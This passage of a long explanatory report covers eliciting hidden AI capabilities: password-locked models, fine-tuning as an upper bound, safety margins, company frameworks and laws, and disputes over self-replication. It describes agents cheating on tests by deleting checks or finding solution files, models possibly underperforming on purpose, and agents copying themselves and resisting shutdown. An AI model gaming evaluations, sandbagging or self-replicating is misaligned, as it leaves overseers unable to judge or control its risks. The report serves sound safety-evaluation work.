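| 99% | 0.4% | 4% |

A failure on the 70% test is fairly reassuring if the model was unlikely to have the ability to begin with. If the model was likely to have it, it probably does despite the failure. People who agree about the test may therefore disagree about what a failure shows because they started with different estimates of how likely the ability was.

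A second test helps only if it could detect an ability that the first one missed. If two independent tests each detect an ability in 70% of the models that have it, together they would miss 9% of those models. Failing both would lower the probability that a model has the ability from 30% to about 4%. But if the second team uses the same prompts and scaffold as the first, it will probably miss the same abilities, so a second failure adds little evidence that the model lacks the ability.

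Testers rarely know the detection rate. To measure it, they would need models they already know have the ability, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Researchers get around this by deliberately planting abilities in models.

### Successes that prove less than they seem to

A success is much stronger evidence than a failure, provided it is real. Agents sometimes pass by looking up answers online, deleting checks that their code fails, or finding a solution file that someone left on the test computer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and scanning the records of runs for cheating.

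A few false passes matter most when the ability is rare. Suppose 1% of models have an ability, 70% of those pass the test, and 2% of the other models pass through a loophole. Out of 1,000 models, about 7 pass because they have the ability and about 20 pass through the loophole, so only about a quarter of the passes are real.

METR warns that a model may have guessed if it solves a few very hard tasks or if its scores on a ten-point task jump between 0 and 9, and that it has probably memorised a known solution if it quotes it word for word. But METR wants specific evidence of memorisation before anyone throws out a high score, because people can easily dismiss an unwelcome result by claiming that the model must have seen the answer.

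A prompt can also make a model look more capable than it is. Some early users told GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense questions, and it seemed able to recognise nonsense. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, used a similar prompt that also allowed "I don't know", and he included sensible questions. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" to three of the sensible questions and said it didn't know the answers to several easy ones. Its correct rejections of nonsense had come partly from a tendency to reject questions in general.

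### Planting an ability and trying to get it back

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models by training open models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Because they could use the password to see each model's full ability, they knew exactly how much they had failed to recover. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining the bug in a piece of code and answering multiple-choice questions.

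Fine-tuning on good worked answers was very effective. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because one letter contains much less information than a full solution. With enough examples, the models came close to their full ability on everything except explaining mistakes in code, where they seem to have had trouble imitating the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead used explanations written by the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, the gap nearly closed.

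The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed well short of their full ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 safety evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude.

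Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training that removed one lock often removed locks with different passwords too. But training on a subject outside the locked set did not work well. A tester who fine-tunes only on harmless tasks could therefore miss much of a model's dangerous ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. The method failed when the locked model produced random text, because there was nothing to reinforce.

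*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the hidden abilities harder to find. It hid them with ordinary password locks and with a lock based on circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone could recover the ability from both kinds of model. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning could recover it from the circuit-broken models.

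Steering, in which testers directly change the model's internal activity as it runs, failed on the multiple-choice questions. Yet the same kind of intervention had worked on Park and colleagues' image models when ordinary prompts failed. How often a method detects a hidden ability depends on why that ability is hard to reach, so a method that works well for one kind may miss another. *The Elicitation Game* found that combining methods helped, and it recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

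### Why natural abilities may be harder to find

An ability that researchers plant in a model and train it to hide differs in several ways from one that is hidden without such training, as GPT-3's arithmetic was. Most of these differences probably make the planted ability easier to recover.

A password lock can be a simple rule to answer badly when the password is missing. Light training may undo such a rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues saw signs that their locks were fragile. Even training on the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score on two of the four tasks. A natural ability might depend on context in a much more complicated way.

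The researchers had also trained the strong behaviour before they hid it, so it may have been easier to elicit than an ability that a model picked up incidentally from its training text. The locked models' bad answers were attempts to imitate better ones, which gave reinforcement learning some useful attempts to reinforce. A model with a naturally hidden ability might never make a useful attempt.

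To check whether adding the lock late made it weak, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that had the lock from the start. The task was to apply simple functions to short lists of numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples as unlocking models that had learned the task before getting the lock. They still needed few examples, which is encouraging, but they had only 18 million parameters.

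Researchers can plant only abilities they already know how to bring out, so their experiments measure how often a method finds abilities of that kind. If there are abilities that no known method can bring out, these experiments will omit them, and the measured detection rate will be too high for the abilities that testers should worry about most.

### What fine-tuning would need to do to set an upper limit

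If a company fine-tunes a model as hard as it can on a dangerous task and the model still fails, the company would like to conclude that the model can't do the task. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, examines when that conclusion is justified. A model may do worse in a test than it could for many reasons, such as an aversion to harmful requests or a habit of imitating what a person would say. It might also underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning gives a reliable upper bound on the model's ability only if all of the following hold.

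Training a model on some tasks may not reveal its ability on others. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, training on the other five may not fix this. More tasks would help, but developers have a reason to keep the two sets different, because training that looks too much like the test may teach the ability instead of revealing it. The failure to unlock a subject by training outside the locked set shows that training can miss underperformance in practice.

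Training doesn't always reward better performance. For example, a model trained to imitate human examples gets no reward for a method that beats them. Redwood Research points out that AI agents on METR's RE-Bench tasks check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. Training an agent to work like the experts might therefore make it worse. Human grading has a similar limit if graders can't tell a brilliant answer from a decent one. Taking more time can partly make up for this, since a person can spend a week judging something a model wrote in five minutes.

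Training can undo a simple habit quickly. Very few examples are needed to get a model to stop refusing requests, for instance. But training may not remove every failure it penalises. Good examples are expensive, so testers may have too few. A failure that affects only a few tasks barely changes the average training loss, so training may leave it in place. In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn from a successful approach that it never tries, and testers can suggest that approach only if they have thought of it.

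Further training may not be able to draw out some of a model's abilities. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical future model that can learn on the job over a month, an ability it gained from training on tasks that lasted days. Developers might be unable to train it on month-long tasks, so fine-tuning would reveal little about how well it learns over a month.

These assumptions are more plausible for some abilities than for others. They fit writing working code well, because testers have many examples and a program can check the answers, but they fit persuading a stranger over several weeks poorly. Even where the assumptions hold, Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning alone won't show what the model could do with tools, a better scaffold or a very large amount of further training.

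When the danger comes from human attackers, testers can estimate the most that attackers could get from a model by comparing them with a test team. Redwood Research's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors trying to get dangerous work out of a model. If that team has more skill and labour than any lone terrorist could muster, its failure is good evidence that a lone terrorist would fail too. But 100 contractors can't find every method that the world's researchers will invent over the next few years. If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better method, and restrict access if the result changes.

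### Elicitation protocols

An elicitation protocol is a procedure for making sure that testers have tried hard enough. In METR's version, testers give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, put it in the best available scaffold and run it on practice tasks that are separate from the final test. They then sort the failures and work on the most important causes. They may stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. Either way, they must first fix or patch every failure that doesn't reflect a real limit of the model.

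If the model refuses on ethical grounds in the final test, or a bug cuts off its instructions, testers should fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, they should count the run as a failure. Someone has to read every run that fell short of full marks and write down why. An outside reviewer can check those explanations against the records.

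Reading the failed runs matters because the detection rate depends on what happened in the run, not on what the testers planned. If the scaffold crashed before the model could act, the run could not have revealed the ability, so a starting estimate of 30% that the model has it should stay at 30%.

METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a model that people already understand, to see whether the score looks right, and perhaps on a password-locked model. METR based the guidelines on experience rather than experiments, and called them reasoned guesses when it published them in 2024.

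AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, adds more practices from laboratory science. Researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They record the methods that didn't work as well as those that did. If they report only that the model failed, the next team won't know what they tried and may repeat the same work.

A tester can also overestimate an ability by picking the best prompt on the same tasks used to score the model. Suppose a model solves each of 20 tasks half the time, regardless of the prompt. If a tester tries 40 prompts on those tasks and keeps the best score, that score will average nearly 15 through luck alone, above the 10 needed to pass in the invented timeline.

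The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets. Testers explore freely with two to five tasks, adjust their methods on about 70–80% of the total, and hold back the remaining 20–30% until the end. These shares are only a rule of thumb. With 20 tasks, the final set would contain only four to six, too few for a precise score, so a small test may need more tasks before testers can safely tune their methods on it.

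### Flat curves and second teams

Since larger token budgets raised scores so much on some tasks, testers should keep increasing the budget until the success rate stops rising. AISI saw no plateau in the two simulated attacks in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, so failing either one at any budget AISI tried is weak evidence about what a model could do with a larger budget.

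A score that levels off over repeated runs is better evidence of a model's limits, but only in that set-up. Glazunov and Brand expected scores on Meta's original security test to level off with repeated runs, but GPT-4 Turbo got a perfect score in their own scaffold.

The most direct check is to let somebody else try. METR asks testers to declare that they don't know of any easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then looks for one. An open contest could go further by offering a prize to anyone who gets the same weights to score well above the official result. Something a bit like this happened, without a prize or rules, in the argument over Claude Mythos Preview, when Vidoc got Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw that the model had missed when run in Semgrep's set-up.

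A second team can also help estimate the detection rate, using a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and check what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose one team finds 12 dangerous skills in a model and a second, working separately, finds 10, including 8 that the first team also found. The first team's detection rate is then perhaps 80%, which suggests that the model has about 15 such skills in all (12 ÷ 0.8). Together, the two teams have found 14.

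The estimate will be too optimistic if both teams overlook the same difficult skills, so contestants should differ in their methods and backgrounds as much as possible. A contest on dangerous abilities would also need some secrecy, because attackers could use a winning method.

### Working out a safety margin

Someone may later get better performance from a model than even the most careful testers did. A safety margin allows for this by triggering action at a lower score than the one thought dangerous. In METR's (2024) example protocol, developers adjust the measured score to account for later elicitation and then compare it with the threshold.

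Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 16 hours, and later elicitation could multiply the measured horizon by seven. A model that measures about 2.3 hours today (16 ÷ 7) could then reach 16 hours with no change to its weights, so action is due when a model measures 2.3 hours.

The less thorough the test, the larger the margin has to be. For the best models, AISI's estimated horizon was about seven times as long at its large token budget as at its small one, so a sevenfold margin is realistic for a test run at the small budget. A test run at the large budget already includes that gain, so the tester shouldn't count it again.

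AISI estimated in February 2026 that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold margin is about 2.8 doublings, so developers would have to act roughly 13 months before the measured horizon reached 16 hours. Newer models have improved faster than that, which would shorten that lead time.

Random error is another reason for caution. Suppose the best estimate of a model's horizon is 1.7 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 2.5. Multiplying by seven raises the estimate to about 12 hours, which is below the 16-hour threshold, but raises the top of the interval to 17.5. A company that has promised to be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold can't yet claim that confidence. METR proposes either rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval falls below the threshold, with a statistical correction for checking more than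 once, or treating the model as above the threshold.

The hardest part of setting a margin is choosing the multiplier. METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 was partly an attempt to measure how large such margins should be, and it found that a better scaffold made little difference. A margin based on that result would have been much too small to cover later gains from larger token budgets. Past gains also vary a lot between models, so a margin based on the average will be too small for some of them, and data on past gains can't include techniques that nobody has invented yet.

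### The cost of false alarms

A large margin will sometimes trigger unnecessary action. With an action level of 2.3 hours, a model measured at 3 hours triggers action even if no one ever gets it beyond 6 hours. The company may then delay a useful product or pay for security it didn't need. If this happens often, people may stop taking the action level seriously.

Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on the stakes as well as the probability. The figures here assume that the precaution would fully prevent the harm. If a model fails the test with a 70% detection rate, an 11% chance remains that it has the ability, and the precaution is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 9 times as bad as the precaution itself. If the model fails the test with a 95% detection rate, the harm would have to be more than about 48 times as bad. A major attack on a power grid could easily be that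 much worse than a delay of a few weeks, but a minor fraud might not be even 9 times as bad as an annoying restriction.

Better elicitation can make both kinds of error rarer. A team that has tried large token budgets, several scaffolds and fine-tuning leaves less for others to find, so it can use a smaller margin without taking more risk. The extra testing costs money, but probably much less than holding back a safe model for a year. METR designed its example protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. It considered this cheap compared with training a leading model.

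METR also suggests that the first response to a crossed threshold be mild. In 2024 it recommended very conservative thresholds, and would say only that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. But when a model crossed a threshold, the developer would often just pause and build better tests before paying for expensive protection against a danger that might not exist. A false alarm would then lead to some delay and another round of testing.

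A company that has just failed its own safety test has a strong incentive to write a new one that it will pass. If it may replace the test each time it fails, its original promise means little. METR wants independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine the new tests and the results. It describes designing a trustworthy process for this review as a key unsolved challenge.

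## Threat assessments that later discoveries can overturn

In the invented timeline, an assessor could safely have written "The model solved 4 of our 20 tasks with our scaffold" in March, but not "The model cannot break into networks". A government that wants to know whether it is in danger would much prefer the second statement, and many published assessments offer something like it.

### What a dated assessment can claim

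A failed test supports the claim that a specific version of a model, with a specific set-up and budget, did not show an ability by a specific date. If the tester omits the version, the claim also covers later models with the same name, and without the date it covers methods that nobody had yet invented.

AISI words one of its results almost this way. It estimates that in its own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in its test. It also warns that the token limit and the simple scaffold understate what models can do, so readers know the estimate is likely to be too low.

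Meta's researchers were less careful in 2024 when they concluded from CyberSecEval 2 that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Google's Naptime scaffold soon got much better results on the same exercises. A dated version of Meta's finding might have read:

By April 2024, no model we tested had scored above 0.05 out of 1 on this set of exercises. Each model had one attempt, saw the whole program at once and had to reply with only the answer. We did not test what the models could do with tools or with room to reason before answering.

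Naptime does not contradict any of this. The last sentence would also have told readers what to try next.

The dated form describes only the past, but a threat assessment is supposed to help people prepare for the future, so the assessor has to add a forecast. In March, the institute could have written that it saw a 15% chance of someone getting the model to solve 10 of the tasks by the end of the year for less than $100,000. The October result would then have been an unlikely outcome that the forecast allowed for. If half of the events to which the institute gave a 15% chance happened, its forecasting would be at fault.

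If an assessment states the record and the forecast in separate sentences, a new discovery can overturn the forecast without invalidating the record. It also helps to list the ways the forecast could fail. For example, the limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) include that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

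The record should also include how long the testers had and what they could do with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside testers, AISI and Apollo Research, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also point out that outsiders can't repeat the original tests unless they still have access to a model after newer versions replace it. If the company had deleted the March weights over the summer, the October team could have tested only a successor, and nobody could have found out whether the March verdict was right.

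### How an argument from inability expires

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the arguments that safety cases typically use. A developer can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The argument from inability is the most convenient for a developer, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon doesn't need a filter to stop it.

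The argument assumes that if the model had the ability, the tests would have shown it. This assumption gets weaker as people invent better ways to elicit abilities, even though the model stays the same. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards may need updating when scaffolds improve.

Suppose the chance that someone gets the model past the threshold is 3% in each month after a failed test. The chance that this has happened is 9% after three months, 17% after six, 31% after a year and 52% after two years. The real monthly chance would vary. It might be high just after release, when many new users are experimenting, and it should fall if skilled people keep trying and failing. But an assessor who would accept a 10% risk and not a 30% one can't rely on the same test for a year.

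The argument can also stop being valid because a model starts passing the tests. Testers often use easier tasks as stand-ins for a dangerous project. If a model can't do a piece of research that takes a person a day, it presumably can't run a research programme that takes a team a year. Once the model succeeds at the one-day task, testers no longer have a good reason to say it can't run the programme, although the success doesn't show that it can.

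Anthropic ran into this problem with its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support a related claim, that the catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. The risk may still have been very low, since METR's criticism is of the argument.

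### The stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had already faced a model that it could neither clear nor show to be dangerous. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 let the company release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and check that the model did not need even more protection before releasing it. Neither rule covered a model that might or might not have passed a threshold.

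When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The capability threshold concerned whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one trial, participants with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning exercise as participants with only the internet.

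The safeguards included filters for a narrow range of weapons-related requests and better protection of the weights against theft. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released on the same day, kept the ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic based this decision on the probability that the model had reached the threshold. If it had waited for somebody to demonstrate the ability, the demonstration might have come from a person who wanted a weapon. The precaution also caused fairly little disruption, because most customers never ask about the topics that the filters cover.

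One could object that no later discovery can refute the statement "we can't rule it out." A company that says it about every model no longer tells the public what its models can do. Adding safeguards on that basis can also be expensive. Anthropic said it was similarly difficult to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated research, but decided that it had not. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

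### What the rules require after a test

The table compares three company policies, a European code and a Californian law. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but AI companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

| Rule | What prompts a new assessment | Margin for later elicitation | Models already released |
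|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | A report every 3 to 6 months, with extra ones for significantly more capable or riskier models | No fixed size | Every report covers them |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new leading model, an unexpectedly large gain from an update, or a significant change in how people can use a model | No fixed size | Covered if their use changes significantly or OpenAI sees a need to reassess |
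| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Regular tests, with no fixed interval | An alert threshold set below the dangerous level | DeepMind may revise its safeguards and safety case |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Good reason to think the last assessment no longer holds, and usually six months for a company's most capable models | Required, with no fixed size | Covered |
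| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A new or substantially modified leading model | None required | Left mostly to the company's own framework |

None of these rules sets a numerical margin, although Anthropic's first policy did. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the early rules included a sixfold buffer and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation. The company measured the buffer in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. It had to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The effective compute of a model that had just met the buffer could therefore increase fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of concern.

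In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer and the 1% rule and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer, and that the three-month schedule had made its teams put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

Anthropic's review of its first year gives some support to this explanation. The company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers had published more than two years earlier. The company's exact timetable had not prevented this mistake, though Anthropic thought the risk of having missed much was low.

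One thorough test can detect more than two weaker ones, especially if the same team runs both weaker tests and misses the same abilities each time. But with a longer interval between tests, a wrong verdict can go uncorrected for longer.

The first policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if others don't.

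Under the current policy, each Risk Report covers all models Anthropic offers to the public on a given date, at most 30 days before publication. If someone found a much better scaffold for an old model, the next regular report would have to cover that model again. The triggers for extra reports concern more capable or riskier models, so a new scaffold for unchanged weights would not clearly lead to an earlier assessment.

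OpenAI's framework gives the clearest reason for retesting, calling any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI tests with the best scaffolds it has and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also promises to follow new techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed, but OpenAI decides when reassessment is needed.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is meant to give warning early enough that the model will not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. In its first framework, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In later versions, it promises regular tests but no longer gives these intervals.

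The EU code deals most directly with later elicitation. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for its safety no longer holds. Its examples include new tools, more computation at the time of use and better evaluation methods, so the October scaffold in the invented timeline would probably qualify. The required safety margin must also allow for the possibility that tests missed some of what the model could do. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying law.

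The code also requires "appropriate" access for outside testers, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can only send requests and read the answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, and at the highest, they can examine everything and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning was the most reliable way to recover abilities researchers had planted in models, so testers who can't fine-tune could miss abilities that someone who stole the weights would find.

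SB 53 leaves the timetable to the companies. They must review their frameworks at least once a year and explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. A better scaffold built by somebody else may not count as a change to the model. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly reported in March that its model failed a test would therefore not break this rule just because another team got the model to pass in October.

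California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had followed its framework. The study assessed documents, so a company with a vague framework may still test its models well. Some of the frameworks have changed since the study.

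### Why released weights need a longer-lasting verdict

A company that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model if a discovery in October overturns its threat assessment. If it had let people download the weights in January, these measures would not affect the copies they already had. Those people could also use light fine-tuning to remove the model's tendency to refuse requests.

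This leaves little besides the argument from inability, which has to hold for as long as anyone might use the weights. With the hypothetical 3% monthly chance, the risk that someone gets a hosted model past the threshold is 31% if the company withdraws it after a year. For weights that stay in use for five years, the risk is 84%.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers used the company's own training methods to fine-tune the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They reported that it did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. This is much stronger evidence that the model can't reach that level than a failed prompt would be, because few attackers could have done better at the time. But the test can't cover methods that people will invent later.

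An old model may also become less of a concern as better ones appear, since an attacker would rather use the better ones. This applies only if the newer models are equally easy to get and misuse. Downloadable weights do help assessment in one way, because anyone can return to them years later and check whether an old verdict was right.

### Telling a better test from a newer model

Vidoc got Claude Opus 4.6 to find a flaw that the model had missed when run in Semgrep's set-up, which corrected what people had believed about that model. A newer model's success would not be a reason to revise the assessment of an older one.

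The difference between an older and a newer model is easy to miss when both have the same name. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks on company networks, and later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the weights). The newer checkpoint completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later iterations of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best AI can do, even without a new release.

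The record that the older checkpoint failed to complete the second attack is therefore still correct. This result alone does not show that AISI underestimated that checkpoint. But the two versions may have differed by only a little training, which could have brought out an ability that the older weights already supported. Someone would have to test the older weights again with better elicitation to find out.

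Verdicts can also change without any new finding about the model, because a risk assessment covers safeguards as well as abilities, and safeguards can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic made its earlier verdict on known chemical and biological weapons less favorable after finding an eleven-month gap in its filters, though it still rated the risk no higher than low.

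### The dispute over self-replication

Some assessments seem to conflict because they use the same word for different abilities. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that AI agents built on two open models had made working copies of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10. The researchers said these systems had crossed a red line. They contrasted this with reports from OpenAI and Google, which had given their own leading models the lowest risk level for self-replication. In March 2025, the Fudan team reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves.

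These results did not refute the two companies' verdicts. The Fudan team's first study tested other companies' models and used a different standard. The researchers counted it as a success if a model created a separate running copy of itself on computers they had provided, with nobody trying to stop it. The greater danger is a model that gets its weights past a company's security, finds its own computers and money, and keeps running while people try to shut it down.

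In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a test that splits self-replication into 20 families of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the families, but on only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions of the tasks. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

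The first Fudan result is that by December 2024, agents built on two downloadable models could copy themselves in that team's set-up at the stated rates. This is compatible with AISI's findings, and it is a useful warning because nobody can recall those models if a later scaffold gets them to do more. The claim that AI had crossed a red line also needs an argument that the line was meant to mark the ability to copy itself without any resistance.

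### Findings about "AI" in general

Many published findings have a similar problem, because their conclusions are broader than their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit put the median paper 10.45 index points behind the best public model. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models as a class. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

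The distance from the best available model also grew, by about 4 index points a year. In 995 of the 12,643 papers from 2025 and early 2026, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or an older model. Of these 995 papers, only 207 named such a model. Most of the others wrote only "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as an early version of GPT-3.5.

Some of the audited papers gave no test date, which makes the audit's results less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that these tests took place 180 days before publication. The median distance was 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and 3.83 when they assumed a year's delay. The models were behind under every assumption, but how far behind depends on dates that the papers should have included.

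Readers usually can't reconstruct the set-up either. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on, though far more of the full texts did. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts disclosed whether the model had access to them. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (about 1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied.

The audit found no evidence that papers concluding "AI can't do this" used especially weak models. Their models were about as far from the best as those in papers with positive conclusions. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for the negative papers, and the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. An outdated model is therefore not a reason to dismiss only the findings one dislikes.

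Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that covers details such as the model version, date, reasoning mode and tools. They want journals to enforce it and funders to require it. Readers could then see what was tested and decide what to rerun, though the checklist would not make old results current.

### When models outgrow the tests

A finding about AI in general also goes out of date much faster than a finding about one model. METR reported in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models' time horizon more than triples in six months, so a perfect measurement of what AI can do in May would be badly out of date by November, even if nobody had found a better way to use the May models.

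Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because there are too few tasks that models fail. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already reported that its updated collection contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. By November, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

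AISI had the same difficulty with its hacking tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest ones every time, even with the small token budget, so AISI couldn't tell how much further the model's ability extends. Longer tasks would help, but finding out how long they take people is expensive. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

METR also added more open-ended tasks, where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures could support an argument from inability, but they too depend on the set-up. They are also harder to recheck later, because other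 judges might have different standards.

Some thresholds don't correspond to a test of one model. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can count as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Anthropic revised this definition on July 8, 2026, to clarify that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools are speeding up research a lot but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

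People disagreed about when Anthropic had reached a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it might imminently meet its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened.

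On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based this on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

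Outsiders can't easily tell whether METR was right about July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.
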